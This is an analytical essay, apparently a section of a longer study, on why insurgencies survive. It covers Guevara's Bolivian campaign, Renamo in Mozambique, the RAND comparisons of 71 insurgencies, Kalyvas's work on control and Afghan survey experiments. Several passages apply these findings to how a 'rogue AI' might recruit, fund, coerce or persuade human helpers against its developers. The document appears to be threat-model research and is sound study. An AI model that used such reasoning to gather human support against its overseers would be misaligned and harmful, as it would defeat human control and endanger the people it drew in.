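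Cubans held the key positions, and Lamberg says the local farmers regarded even miners from the Bolivian highlands as foreigners. On 31 December 1966 Mario Monje, head of the Bolivian Communist Party, came to the camp and asked to lead the war for as long as it stayed within Bolivia. This would have put a Bolivian in charge, but Guevara refused to give up military command. Monje told the Bolivians in the camp to choose between the guerrillas and the party. All of them stayed, but the party as a whole did not join. Guevara thought the break might slow him down but would free him from political commitments.

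Mainstream Weekly reports that Castro later accused Monje of treachery. The Bolivian researcher Soria Galvarro, in *Andares del Che en Bolivia*, thinks the party's leaders were hedging, ready to claim a share of a victory or disown a defeat. Either way, the party could have done little to win over the south-eastern peasants. It had more influence among the miners, who were in open conflict with the government but too far away for Guevara to recruit. In late June soldiers occupied three mining districts, and a clash there reportedly killed 21 people.

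### The last weeks

On 31 August soldiers ambushed and destroyed the lost rearguard at a river crossing. Guevara March, Guevara's son, attributes the ambush to a betrayal. In mid-September the police arrested 15 people who had been supplying the guerrillas. According to Time's *Che*, the army's pursuit forced the band to abandon most of its stores, including Guevara's asthma medicine.

Kornbluh's chronology shows how villagers received the survivors. On 22 September one of the band's Bolivian leaders lectured the people of Alto Seco on its aims while the local authorities were away alerting the army. Two days later all but one of the peasants at a ranch fled when the band arrived. When it reached La Higuera on 26 September, the men of the village had already gone, and soldiers killed three guerrillas as they tried to leave. On 7 October the band met an old woman herding goats and paid her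 50 pesos to keep quiet, with little hope that she would. The next day a peasant woman, perhaps the same one, told the army that she had heard voices in a ravine. Soldiers surrounded it, wounded and captured Guevara, and shot him on 9 October.

### Other reasons for the defeat

Soldiers from a new Ranger battalion of about 650 men caught Guevara. American special forces had trained the battalion, and CIA agents helped to find him. Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, called the result proof that "preventive medicine" worked against young insurgencies. American help probably explains why the band was defeated in October rather than months later. It cannot explain the lack of recruits, because Guevara described his isolation as total at the end of April, just as the American and Bolivian governments were signing the training agreement. The battalion was still in training when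 other troops wiped out his rearguard. The United States also gave far more help to the South Vietnamese government, which still lost control of its villages.

Terrain did more damage early on. The zone was jungle and dry mountain with few inhabitants, and the band's maps showed rivers in the wrong places. But Guevara had chosen it for its remoteness, and in his book he recommends wild, thinly populated country. Under the foco theory, guerrillas operate where the army is weakest, which is usually where there are fewest people to recruit.

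Guevara was also unlucky. Deserters gave away the camp in March, before he was ready, and a whirlpool took one of the drowned men along with six rifles and most of the rearguard's ammunition. With another year of quiet he might have built some peasant support. But he had spent his first four months digging supply caches, exploring and hiding from the neighbours, one of whom suspected him of making cocaine. The organiser in Ai Ngai had spent the same stage making offers to farmers, whereas Guevara was waiting to fight first, in keeping with his theory.

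The band's loss of contact with the city is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss. In June Guevara wanted 50 to 100 men from the city, along with medicine and equipment. If the men and supplies had arrived, the band could have lasted longer even if no peasants had joined it.

### What one failure can prove

Guevara claimed only that an insurrection *can* create the conditions for revolution, and a single failure does not refute that. He could have said that Bolivia lacked the minimum conditions. But if those include peasants who want land and a government that has lost its claim to rule, then most of the conditions for revolution must exist before the fighting starts, and the band creates much less than he promised. Lamberg, a critic of Castro, argues that this was true even of Cuba, where a revolutionary situation existed before the guerrillas formed. The wider record is stronger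 evidence against the theory than Bolivia alone. Similar bands had already failed in Argentina in 1964 and Peru in 1965, and in Lamberg's judgement, no movement on the Cuban model had seriously threatened a Latin American government by 1970.

Guevara's Bolivian campaign is weak evidence that guerrillas need popular support to survive, because his men also lacked medicine, reliable maps and any dependable link to the outside. Lamberg mainly blames the strategy, but he concedes that the tactical mistakes alone would have doomed the band. We therefore cannot tell from Bolivia whether an equally unwelcome force with a steady supply of weapons and men would have survived. Renamo, a rebel army that foreign sponsors built in Mozambique, had few local roots at the start and survived for years.

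## Renamo in Mozambique: a rebel army built with foreign sponsors

Renamo, the Mozambican National Resistance, fought Mozambique's government until 1992. The country had become independent from Portugal in 1975 under Frelimo, a liberation movement that soon adopted Marxism-Leninism. Frelimo sheltered guerrillas who were fighting the white minority government of neighbouring Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Rhodesia's secret service responded in 1976 by forming Renamo from Mozambican exiles.

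### Two sponsors

Renamo's first recruits were former soldiers of the Portuguese colonial army and disgraced Frelimo guerrillas. According to Seibert (2003), in *The vagaries of violence and power in post-colonial Mozambique*, the Rhodesians gave them three months' training and no political programme. The Rhodesians also paid a monthly salary, with a bonus for each successful operation, and the money was an important reason for young men to join. Others were forced to join. In Renamo's first attack, in February 1977, two men stopped a school bus to kidnap students for training. One of the two men was André Matsangaíssa, who had escaped from a Frelimo re-education camp. He became Renamo's leader, and later that year he raided the same camp and took 75 detainees back to Rhodesia.

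The force had more than 900 members by the end of 1978, but it nearly disappeared soon afterwards. Government troops killed Matsangaíssa in October 1979, and white rule in Rhodesia ended a few months later. In June 1980 the army captured the base where Renamo had gathered its men, killing almost 300 and taking 300 prisoner. Jentzsch (2022) judges in *A War over People* that this largely destroyed the organisation.

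South Africa's white government rebuilt Renamo to weaken Mozambique, which harboured the African National Congress, the main movement against apartheid. The South Africans opened a training camp on their own soil, restarted Renamo's radio station, and delivered weapons by air and along a 2,000-kilometre coast that Mozambique could not guard. Seibert writes that Renamo grew from 500 to 8,000 fighters within two years, while Jentzsch cites figures of about 2,000 in early 1980 and 10,000 a year later. By mid-1984 the war had reached all ten provinces.

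Mao's doctrine holds that a beaten force survives because villagers hide it and replace its losses, but Renamo survived its worst defeat because a foreign army did both. This is the strongest evidence against the doctrine in Renamo's history, though it applies only to the early years. In March 1984 South Africa promised to end its support, and although some of its officials broke the promise, the aid shrank. Four years later Walter Barrows, the US government's national intelligence officer for Africa, listed the remaining aid in *The Gersony Report and RENAMO* (Barrows 1988) as communications equipment, training, medicine, small arms and perhaps tactical intelligence. American analysts agreed that losing all of it would weaken Renamo but not cripple it. By then Renamo was getting most of what it needed inside Mozambique.

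### Recruits, food and labour by force

A survey during demobilisation found that Renamo had recruited 87 per cent of its fighters by force. The figure for government soldiers was 82 per cent, so forced recruitment alone does not show that Renamo was less popular than its enemy. At least two in five Renamo fighters were under 18 when they joined. According to Seibert, Renamo kept its recruits by moving them far from home, making some children kill a parent or other relative so that they could not go back, and executing people who tried to escape. Those who escaped risked punishment by the government as collaborators. Renamo also offered rewards such as loot and promotion, and some abducted men became generals.

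These methods worked surprisingly well. When the government offered an amnesty in 1988, about 4,000 fighters surrendered over two years, but Renamo recruited more than that in the same period. It still had over 22,000 fighters to demobilise when the war ended.

The fullest account of how Renamo got food and labour comes from Robert Gersony, a consultant the US State Department hired to find out why so many Mozambicans were fleeing. Cultural Survival's *Rebels Create Havoc in Mozambique* reproduces his 1988 report. In about eleven weeks Gersony interviewed 196 refugees and displaced people at 25 sites in five countries. He selected them as randomly as he could, without regard to what they had suffered, but favoured recent arrivals. The refugees came from 48 districts, and most were farmers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Gersony worked through interpreters, whom he usually chose himself,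 and in some countries a local official sat in.

From their accounts, Gersony distinguished three kinds of area:

- In **tax areas**, families lived scattered on their own land. Fighters came every week or month to demand food, livestock and sex, and made local people carry the goods. Gersony thought Renamo kept these demands just low enough that people would not risk running away.
- In **control areas**, captives worked Renamo's fields six days a week and grew their own food on the seventh. They also carried food and ammunition, sometimes for a week at a time, because Renamo had almost no vehicles. About 60 per cent of the former porters had seen, or had credible reports of, guards killing porters on the way.
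- In **destruction areas**, Renamo attacked villages at dawn, looted and burned them, and marched some of the survivors away. These captives replaced those who had died or escaped from the control areas.

Renamo also forced people to provide intelligence and shelter. Before an attack, its men questioned farmers in their fields or abducted a villager or two to learn where the soldiers and officials lived. A local police force, which included minor colonial officials whom Frelimo had dismissed, watched the captives and patrolled the edges of the control areas with knives and machetes. Renamo sheltered first in Rhodesia and South Africa, and later in Malawi. As it spread, it built bases in the forest and settled civilians in rings around them to disguise the bases and act as a human shield.

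The refugees said they got nothing in return except the chance to stay alive. Hardly any remembered Renamo explaining what it was fighting for.

### How many people did Renamo kill?

Gersony estimated that Renamo might have murdered 100,000 civilians. About 170 refugees who had arrived in 1987 and 1988, each from a different family, reported roughly 600 murders by Renamo, 94 per cent of all the murders they described. There were at least 200,000 displaced families, and applying the same rate to 200,000 would give about 700,000 deaths. That total would count many deaths more than once, because several families from one village could report the same killing. Gersony called his much lower figure conservative but did not show how he had reached it.

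Barrows called the extrapolation statistically unjustified, though State Department intelligence analysts noted that the true number could just as easily be higher. The Heritage Foundation's *The Controversial State Department Report on Mozambique* criticized Gersony for asking only about the war and so missing Frelimo's other abuses. Barrows also doubted that government troops had been as blameless as the refugees' accounts implied.

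A bigger problem for judging popular support is that Gersony interviewed people who had fled. They could describe how Renamo had treated them, but people content to live under Renamo had no reason to flee to a refugee camp. Barrows suggested adding a fourth category, "support areas". Several foreign hostages had reported after their release that villagers did not seem afraid when Renamo columns arrived.

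### The chiefs of Erati

The French anthropologist Christian Geffray found such an area in Erati, a district in the northern province of Nampula. He had worked there for nine months between 1983 and 1985 and returned in 1988, during the war. His account, *Vivre et manger en guerre au Mozambique*, begins with Frelimo's plan to gather scattered farming families into communal villages.

At first people built the houses that officials required in the villages but went on living at home. The villages still caused resentment. The groups who owned the land under each village used the new political offices to dominate their neighbours, and they controlled the cooperative shop, the only place to buy manufactured goods. Frelimo had stripped the traditional chiefs of authority, and its officials humiliated and sometimes jailed and beat them. In March 1985, as Renamo approached, the army and militia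 burned the houses outside the villages and forced everyone in. Some families ended up more than ten kilometres from their old homes, and many went hungry within months.

Renamo offered to reverse all this. Its men killed village secretaries, party officials and militiamen, along with their families. They burned the village houses but spared ancestral altars, chapels and mosques. They restored the chiefs and told people to go back to their land. In 1986 whole chiefdoms went over to Renamo, and men sharpened machetes and spears to fight beside it.

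Only part of the district joined, however, and almost all who did were Macuane, whom the colonial government had also marginalized. Groups that had supplied local officials since colonial times collectively stayed loyal to Frelimo. Forced resettlement had affected everyone, so it cannot explain the split by itself. The Macuane's exclusion predated resettlement and gave Renamo something close to a natural constituency that Renamo had done nothing to create.

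The chiefs and Renamo then settled into an exchange. The base at Mariri held about 300 soldiers, most of whom Renamo had abducted from distant regions. Geffray calculated that feeding them two meals a day, each with 300 grams of cassava flour, took 180 kilograms of flour a day, or about 66 tonnes a year. Every chief had a fixed day of the week to deliver his people's share. In 1987 one chief who was short of his quota secretly raided hamlets on the government side and handed over the stolen food as his tax. Thousands of people living around the base acted as sentries, reporting suspicious movements within about ten kilometres. In return, Renamo kept the government's army away and left the chiefs to settle local disputes.

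The Party in Long An had also collected heavy taxes from people who did not want the government back, but it gave them much more than Renamo did. People under Renamo in Erati grew steadily poorer. Rebel families had no market, no new clothes and almost no salt, and during a food shortage in 1986–87 Renamo shot people for stealing cassava. Seibert reports a similar decline elsewhere, as Renamo lost people's initial goodwill through abductions and food levies. Peasants fled or hid their crops, and Renamo used more terror.

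Many people in Erati avoided taking sides. After Renamo burned some villages several times, families there put up rows of tiny, empty straw huts where their houses had stood, to show Frelimo that they were loyal. They actually lived in hidden homesteads near their fields, where Renamo left them alone in some areas. Local officials went along with this and told their superiors that the villagers had rebuilt.

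### How foreign was Renamo?

Scholars argued bitterly about Renamo's popular support in 1989, in a dispute Jentzsch summarises. Gervase Clarence-Smith held that forced resettlement had created opposition that Renamo could exploit. William Minter relied on Gersony's interviews to argue that Renamo had no popular base and took what it needed. Paul Fauvet pointed out that the provinces with the most people in communal villages in 1980 were not the ones where Renamo later became strongest. Michel Cahen replied that a foreign attack had turned into a civil war in the early 1980s, and that South Africa could not have built such a movement without discontent inside the country.

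Fauvet's comparison is weaker than it looks because a count from 1980 misses the kind of resettlement that Geffray saw. The army created most of Nampula's villages only when the war reached the province. Still, Erati may not be typical, since in some places people sided with Renamo because of quarrels within or between communities that had little to do with resettlement or chiefs.

The 1994 elections, held under United Nations supervision, are strong evidence that Renamo had some popular following. It won about 38 per cent of the parliamentary vote, against 44 per cent for Frelimo. Its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, took about 34 per cent in the presidential election, which the incumbent, Joaquim Chissano, won with 53 per cent. Seibert notes that Renamo did best in the centre and north, while Frelimo dominated the south. But people voted two years after the fighting stopped, and some may have wanted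 mainly to punish Frelimo, so little can be inferred from the result about how many of them had fed Renamo willingly in 1982.

Jentzsch concludes that foreign support mattered more at the beginning and local support later, and that opposition to Frelimo did more to keep the war going than enthusiasm for Renamo. The sequence of events in Erati supports this. Renamo was already a large army with weapons and radios when it arrived. The chiefs there already had reason to rebel, but they went to war only once an armed force could protect them.

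### Investors and consumers

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein thinks outside support also shaped how Renamo behaved. His book *Inside Rebellion* (2007) draws on interviews with nearly 200 fighters and civilians in Mozambique, Uganda and Peru. He divides the resources rebel leaders start with into economic endowments, such as drug money or a foreign patron, and social endowments, such as shared ethnicity, religion or ideology.

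He argues that recruits know their own motives but leaders can't see them. Some recruits are "investors", who accept hardship now for a cause that may bring rewards later. Others are "consumers", who want quick rewards. A group that can pay immediately attracts consumers and has no reliable way to screen them out. Poverty screens them out because a poor group can offer only promises, which few people will accept unless they are committed or trust the leaders through some existing tie.

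In Weinstein's account, this difference affects how the whole organisation behaves. Leaders who recruit consumers have to tolerate looting or lose their men. The looting turns villagers against the group. Because the group has few local ties, it struggles to tell who is working for the enemy, so it punishes people indiscriminately and provokes more resistance. These habits are hard to change later because civilians have learned to expect them. Uganda's National Resistance Army, which had little money and recruited through ethnic ties, worked with elected village councils and was comparatively restrained. Renamo, which had a patron, committed the vast majority of the killings in Mozambique's war.

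One of Weinstein's witnesses, whom he calls Luis, was 17 when Renamo came to Maríngue, in central Mozambique, in 1979. Many people there already thought the government favoured the south, so Renamo might have won their support. Instead, its men cut off a local leader's ear, killed seven people in public and took boys away. Luis understood what they were fighting for but could not make sense of their brutality.

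Renamo fits Weinstein's prediction better than it fits his explanation. The salaried recruits of the Rhodesian years could well have been consumers, but boys abducted at gunpoint were neither consumers nor investors. Poor discipline wasn't the main cause of the violence either. Barrows described Renamo as tightly disciplined and centrally directed, and Seibert thinks its leaders approved even the large massacres. Renamo was also less cruel where it had local support, although its sponsors were the same everywhere. A simpler explanation is that rebels with outside weapons and money can keep fighting even after making enemies of villagers, unlike rebels who depend on villagers' goodwill.

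### Resources without people

Renamo shows that a force can begin a long war with almost no popular support if somebody else provides the money, weapons and refuge. A rogue AI with money might be able to do the same, but even with outside resources, Renamo needed thousands of people to grow food, carry loads and keep watch. Geffray observed that when the government army wanted to stop Renamo from returning to a base, it removed the population from the surrounding countryside, because the rebels could not live without it. Renamo relied on force instead of the population's sympathy, and that required armed men on the spot. An AI would have to find such men before it could coerce anyone in this way.

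If Weinstein is right about recruitment, an AI that could offer only money would tend to attract people who leave when the payments stop or the risks rise. Renamo kept reluctant members from leaving with guards, distance from home and public executions, none of which an AI could easily arrange remotely.

Renamo's sponsors were also states. They could train fighters on territory where Mozambique's army could not easily follow, fly in weapons, and rebuild a shattered force in months. An AI with only money could buy little of this, and governments could freeze its accounts. It might do better if a state helped it for reasons of its own, but the state might not stay in control. Ken Flower, who ran the Rhodesian secret service, came to worry that he had created a monster. By 1988, American analysts thought South Africa could influence Renamo but not command it.

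Finally, Renamo could take up grievances that already existed. Frelimo had humiliated the chiefs and burned people's homes, and Renamo could offer to undo the damage. An AI could also try to take up existing grievances, but the chiefs of Erati supported Renamo because it could keep an army out of their territory. This war alone cannot show whether the sponsors or the grievances did more to sustain Renamo, because Renamo had both for most of it.

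## Seventy-one insurgencies compared: sympathy against supplies

No single war can settle whether sympathy or supplies matter more, but two RAND studies cover enough wars to include some in which insurgents had one without the other. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), by Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill, compares 30 insurgencies. *Paths to Victory* (2013), which the three wrote with Molly Dunigan, compares 71. The US Department of Defense sponsored both because it wanted to know how governments defeat insurgents. Both studies therefore record whether each government had popular support and whether it had cut off the insurgents' tangible support. We have to infer what mattered to the insurgents from these results about governments.

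### How the authors scored the wars

The 30 cases came from a list of 89 insurgencies since 1934 compiled by Martin Libicki, another RAND researcher. Libicki included conflicts between a state and an armed group that wanted to take over a government or region, or to change policy by force, if they killed at least 1,000 people and averaged at least 100 deaths a year. He left out coups. Paul and his co-authors took the 30 most recently begun insurgencies that had ended, all of which fell between 1978 and 2008. In 2013 they added 41 more wars, going back to 1944. For their main tests they removed 12 wars, one because its outcome was unclear and the others because colonial rule or apartheid was ending anyway, which left 59 core cases.

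A war that lasts ten years can go through several strategies, so the study split most cases into two to five phases. A new phase began when the government's approach, the insurgents' approach or outside conditions changed markedly. The main tests used the decisive phase, which was usually the last. In Nagorno-Karabakh, however, Armenian insurgents seized most of the territory they wanted in the second phase. The government was pushing them back in the third when Russia forced a settlement that left them with much of that territory. The study therefore treated the second phase as decisive.

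For each case in the 2010 study, one analyst read the available histories in English and marked 76 statements as true or false for every phase. RAND's volume of case histories gives the rule for deciding who won. A government lost if it fell or lost the disputed region, and won if it survived without major concessions. If it survived but made major concessions, the analyst judged which side had done better. By this rule governments won 8 of the 30 wars and lost 22, although 9 of those defeats were mixed results that favoured the insurgents.

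The authors measured popular support with a single statement, that most people in the area of conflict favoured the government's side. They measured tangible support with ten statements, including whether the government had disrupted the insurgents' recruiting, finances, intelligence and weapons supply, and whether less help was crossing the border. A government counted as having cut the insurgents' supplies if at least three of the ten were true. The authors chose that threshold after looking at the results, because it separated winners from losers.

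### When the two parted

In 25 of the 30 wars, the government either had majority support and cut the insurgents' supplies, or lacked that support and failed to cut them. In the other five, the government won only when it cut the supplies. The governments of Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan had majority support but couldn't stop supplies that came mainly from abroad, and all three lost. Turkey, fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), and Croatia, fighting Serb separatists, cut the supplies without majority support, and both won.

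The larger study gave nearly the same result. RAND reports that every winning government had substantially reduced the insurgents' supplies, and that only two governments did so and still lost. Three governments had majority support but left the supplies largely intact, and all three lost. Fourteen cut the supplies while the insurgents kept their popular support, and 12 won. Governments won 28 of the 59 core cases, so we can work out the remaining figures by subtraction, assuming that every case can be clearly classified by both supplies and popular support.

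| | Government cut the insurgents' supplies | Government did not cut them |
|---|---|---|
| Government had majority support | Won 16 of 16 | Won 0 of 3 |
| Government lacked majority support | Won 12 of 14 | Won 0 of 26 |

Governments won 28 of the 30 wars in which they cut the insurgents' supplies, and none of the 29 in which they did not. Once a government had cut the supplies, popular support made little further difference, which the study summarizes as "tangible support trumps popular support".

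Popular support still mattered. By the same count, governments with majority support won 16 of 19 wars, while the rest won 12 of 40. RAND's *Improving U.S. Counterinsurgency Operations*, which examined 90 insurgencies since the Second World War, found a similar gap: governments with high popular support won two-thirds of the completed wars, and those with medium or low support won less than a third. In the table, governments with majority support also cut the insurgents' supplies in 16 of 19 cases, but those without it did so in only 14 of 40. Sympathy seems to matter mainly because supplies tend to come with it. Mao and Lawrence were right about the usual case, in which guerrillas live off the people around them.

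The exceptions are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because these movements lacked a majority in the war zone but had some supporters from the start. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, which won in Rwanda, had formed among Tutsi refugees in Uganda, who were willing to fight to return home. Moldova's separatists had many Russian-speaking supporters and help from a Russian army stationed there. These movements relied on a committed minority, a foreign state or both instead of a friendly majority.

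Croatia and Turkey were also the only two of the eight winners in the 2010 study that used both escalating repression and collective punishment in the decisive phase. When the Croatian army retook the main Serb-held region in 1995, most of the Serbs living there fled, so the government did not have to govern a hostile population. Turkey's victory is less certain than its score implies, because fighting with the PKK later resumed. Repression generally worked badly. Of the 33 governments in the 2013 study that used both methods, 23 lost.

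The study also tested three of the ways insurgents try to win people over: showing their strength through attacks, discrediting the government and providing basic services. Insurgents did at least two of these in 19 of the 22 wars they won and 5 of the 8 they lost. The study took this as strong evidence that such efforts do not matter, but with only eight defeats, the gap is too uncertain to support such a firm conclusion. A different combination separated wins from losses better. In 18 wars the insurgents kept up their numbers and resources, discredited the government and avoided critical mistakes, and they won all 18.

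An insurgency can also last for years and still lose. Across all 71 wars, the insurgencies that governments defeated lasted a median of 11 years, against just under 8 for those that succeeded. Even after governments were doing more things right than wrong by the study's count, the wars they went on to win lasted a median of nearly six more years. Cutting the insurgents' supplies, however, was associated with a shorter war.

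### Which cause did the work?

The study used qualitative comparative analysis to look for the most important cause. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed this method for sets of cases that are too large for a historian to keep in mind but too small for most statistics. It treats each war as a combination of conditions that are either present or absent. The researcher lists every combination that occurred, with its outcome, in a "truth table", and a computer then removes the conditions that make no difference to the outcome.

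Suppose governments won whenever conditions A and B were both present, and also whenever A was present without B. In Ragin's notation, this is AB + Ab = A, where a lowercase letter means the condition is absent and a plus sign means "or". B drops out because governments won with or without it. The computer repeats this step until it reaches the shortest combinations that still account for every outcome.

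Applied to the 12 most successful approaches in the 2010 study, the method produced 16 explanations that fitted the 30 wars equally well. One consisted only of cutting the insurgents' supplies, and another combined good communication with the public and an ability to adapt. The winners had done so many things right at the same time that the results don't show which ones mattered.

Repeating the analysis with stricter definitions left four explanations, and cutting supplies was still the only approach that accounted for all 30 outcomes by itself. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) fairly cautiously calls the insurgents' tangible support "a critical center of gravity", the military term for what a side's strength depends on.

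In the larger set of wars, every winning government had cut the insurgents' supplies, shown that it was committed to winning, and adapted when the insurgents changed their methods. No losing government had done all three. The two governments that cut supplies and lost must therefore have failed on commitment or adaptation. An insurgency that loses its supplies can still win if the government is half-hearted or slow to adapt, but this rarely happened.

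### Reasons for caution

The most serious problem is that the measure of supplies overlaps with the outcome. Two of the ten statements are that the insurgents could not maintain or increase their numbers and that they had become much less able to replace their resources. Both are likely to be true of a movement that is losing for any reason, including defeat in battle. The authors recognised that critics might reduce some of their findings to "you win because you are winning", but replied that there are good theoretical reasons to expect the approaches they tested to affect the outcome. That is reasonable for supplies, but it leaves open how much of the near-perfect fit comes from the overlap.

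The comparison also favoured supplies. A government counted as having cut the insurgents' supplies if any three of ten statements were true, and the researchers chose that threshold knowing the outcomes. Popular support was measured by a single statement, so it had no threshold to adjust. A more detailed measure of sympathy might have matched the outcomes better.

The scores depend on individual judgement. The analysts say that none of them is an expert on most of these wars and that some of the scores are probably wrong. They met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but lacked the resources to have a second analyst score each case independently. Popular support must have been especially hard to judge, because few of these wars had reliable opinion polls. An analyst who knew that the insurgents had won could easily infer that people had supported them.

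John Fishel, commenting on Small Wars Journal's *Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (2013), objected that it included no test of whether its tables could have arisen by chance. The authors considered such tests unnecessary because they had studied every completed insurgency in their period, not a sample. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. If eight victories had fallen at random among the 30 wars, they would have matched the eight wars with reduced supplies about once in 5.9 million tries, though this figure overstates the evidence because the threshold was chosen afterwards. Chance could more easily explain why three popular governments lost. Governments lost slightly more than half of the core cases, so three picked at random would all be defeats about one time in seven.

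Another commenter in the same Small Wars Journal discussion complained that such studies show correlation, not cause and effect. An able government might both cut off supplies and win battles, without the first causing the second. The cases in which sympathy and supplies did not go together help a little, because they at least rule out that supplies matter only as a sign of popularity.

The list of wars also leaves out every band that the police or army destroyed before it could grow. Guevara's Bolivian campaign, for example, is missing because it killed far fewer than 1,000 people. Every insurgency in the study had already found enough help from somewhere to fight a substantial war. The RAND results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what happens to established insurgencies that lose their supplies, but almost none about the chances of a group that starts with no supporters.

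### Helping a side one does not like

In *Rebellion and Authority* (1970), Leites and Wolf had explained why sympathy and supplies need not go together. They argued that the usual theory covered only why people want a rebellion, or what an economist would call demand. They thought supply mattered at least as much. Without changing anyone's opinion, a government can make the rebels' inputs scarcer or more expensive, disrupt the organisation that turns those inputs into attacks, destroy the rebel forces, or protect people and property so that attacks do less damage.

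People's actions therefore matter more than their feelings. Rebels can buy rice from a farmer who dislikes them, but they get nothing from a sympathiser who is too frightened to help.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt the common remedy of handing out fertiliser and livestock. Villagers may become more grateful to the government, but they also have more food for the rebels to buy or tax. Leites and Wolf thought governments should tie such benefits to the behaviour they wanted. The Party in Long An had done something similar on the rebel side when it gave families land and then asked for their sons and their taxes.

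The 2010 RAND study tested a "cost-benefit" approach close to theirs, which meant making it harder to run an insurgency and less worthwhile to help one. All eight winning governments met the study's standard for this approach, but only 2 of the 22 losing governments did. Some governments discouraged people from helping rebels by punishing whole communities, but the study gives little reason to copy them. In 14 of the 22 wars that insurgents won, repression had put the government ahead for a time before it lost. Punishment can stop people from helping rebels in the short term but later give them a reason to fight.

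Hazelton takes a harsher view in *The Hearts and Minds fallacy*, arguing that governments win by using force against both insurgents and civilians and by striking bargains that require fairly small concessions to rival elites, such as men with followers or guns. They need neither popular support nor reforms for everyone, Hazelton argues. The Erati case gives some support to the claim about elites, though from the rebel side, because Renamo dealt with a few chiefs who each delivered food from a whole community. The claim about force is harder to reconcile with RAND's counts, although some governments have used repression and won.

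In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains why people help a side they dislike, starting from the danger of being caught helping the other. A villager who informs on the rebels needs the army close enough to protect him. If it leaves at night, the rebels may kill him by morning. Once one side firmly controls a village, helping it is safe and helping its enemy is very dangerous, so most people collaborate with whoever is in control, whatever they thought before the war. An outsider who counts the collaborators may conclude that the village is loyal, when it would have behaved the same way under the other side.

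Kalyvas divided a war-torn country into five zones. One side has complete control in zone 1 and the other in zone 5. In zones 2 and 4, one side is dominant but its enemy can still get in. In zone 3 the two are evenly matched. To kill selectively, picking out particular people for what they have done, a side needs local people to identify them. Under complete control there are few enemies left to identify. In the evenly contested zone there are many, but nobody dares to inform on them because the other side could take revenge. Selective killing should therefore be most common in zones 2 and 4, where informers feel fairly safe and the enemy still has helpers within reach.

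The prediction was surprising, because one might expect the most killing where the struggle is most even. Kalyvas tested it village by village in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where Communist-led partisans fought the German occupiers and their Greek allies in 1943 and 1944. He used interviews and court records to reconstruct who controlled each village and who died there. Selective killing happened mostly where he expected, and there was little of it in the evenly contested villages. Many informers also had private motives, such as a family feud or a property dispute.

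Control does not fully explain why people collaborate. *Winning Hearts and Minds During COIN Campaigns* (Small Wars Journal, 2012; "COIN" means counterinsurgency) disputes both Kalyvas's emphasis on control and Lawrence and Mao's expectation that help would follow from sympathy. It argues that people collaborate for diverse reasons. In Erati, for example, each group's colonial history was a better predictor of which side it took than the position of the armies was.

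A movement also needs some helpers before it has control. In Ai Ngai, the few men who drove out the government in 1960 had agreed to help the Party while the government still held the hamlet. Kalyvas accepts that people may have strong loyalties at the outset, but thinks that control outweighs them as a war goes on. If so, sympathy matters most at the beginning, when a movement is too weak to protect its helpers or punish informers. A rogue AI would be in that position for as long as it held no territory, and people could safely inform on its helpers almost everywhere.

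### Whose violence people forgive

The RAND researchers had to infer people's sympathies from histories. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai measured sympathies during a war for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). Early in 2011, their interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages across five Afghan provinces inhabited mostly by Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban drew most of its fighters. The Taliban was then fighting the Afghan government and the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a NATO-led foreign force.

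Few villagers would tell a stranger that they supported the Taliban, and many had reason to hide any sympathy for ISAF. The researchers therefore used an endorsement experiment. Interviewers described a proposed reform, such as changes to the prisons or direct elections for district councils, and asked each man how strongly he supported it. They randomly assigned the men to three groups. One group heard only the proposal, another heard that foreign forces backed it, and a third heard that the Taliban did.

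Suppose, with invented figures, that a reform averages 3.6 on a five-point scale when nobody endorses it and 3.2 when ISAF does. The groups differ only by chance, so the drop of 0.4 suggests that the men think less of a proposal because it comes from ISAF. They never have to say what they think of ISAF itself. The researchers repeated this with four reforms, in case one was unusual, and used a statistical model to estimate support for each side. They also asked the men whether either side had harmed them.

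Men who reported harm by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, but men who reported harm by the Taliban showed no greater support for ISAF. Lyall and his co-authors explained this by group loyalty. People tend to excuse a member of their own group on the grounds that he may have had no choice, but see the same act by an outsider as proof of bad character. Most of the Taliban were fellow Pashtuns, and ISAF's soldiers were foreigners.

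The random assignment makes the measure of support fairly trustworthy, but the harm was not random. ISAF may have done more damage in places that already favoured the Taliban, although the researchers adjusted for many differences between men and villages. The survey also covered only men in one part of one country. It measured attitudes, and if Kalyvas is right, some men who came to dislike ISAF would still have given it information in villages it controlled.

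The result is discouraging for outsiders who want civilians' loyalty. An outsider that hurts civilians loses support and strengthens its enemy, and it cannot count on regaining that support when its enemy hurts civilians too. ISAF faced this disadvantage even though it had vastly more money than the Taliban. It could buy cooperation or protect people who cooperated, as Leites and Wolf would have advised, but the cooperation would last only as long as the money or protection did.

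A rogue AI might start out as even more of an outsider than ISAF. If people judged it as these men judged foreign soldiers, one attack that killed bystanders could undo much of its persuasion. But some people already talk to an AI every day. They may not see it as a stranger, and might excuse it as readily as the villagers excused the Taliban.

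## Persuasion: trials of AI against expert human persuaders

A rogue AI could try to win helpers by arguing for its cause. It would need a way to reach people, but no territory and little money. Researchers have measured how well AI systems argue, mostly because they worry about elections. They tested arguments about housing, candidates or charities, but never asked people to help an AI against its own developers, so their results apply to a rogue AI only by extrapolation.

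### Debaters, canvassers and AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with the most skilled human persuaders the researchers could recruit. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. They faced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all four companies have since released newer models.

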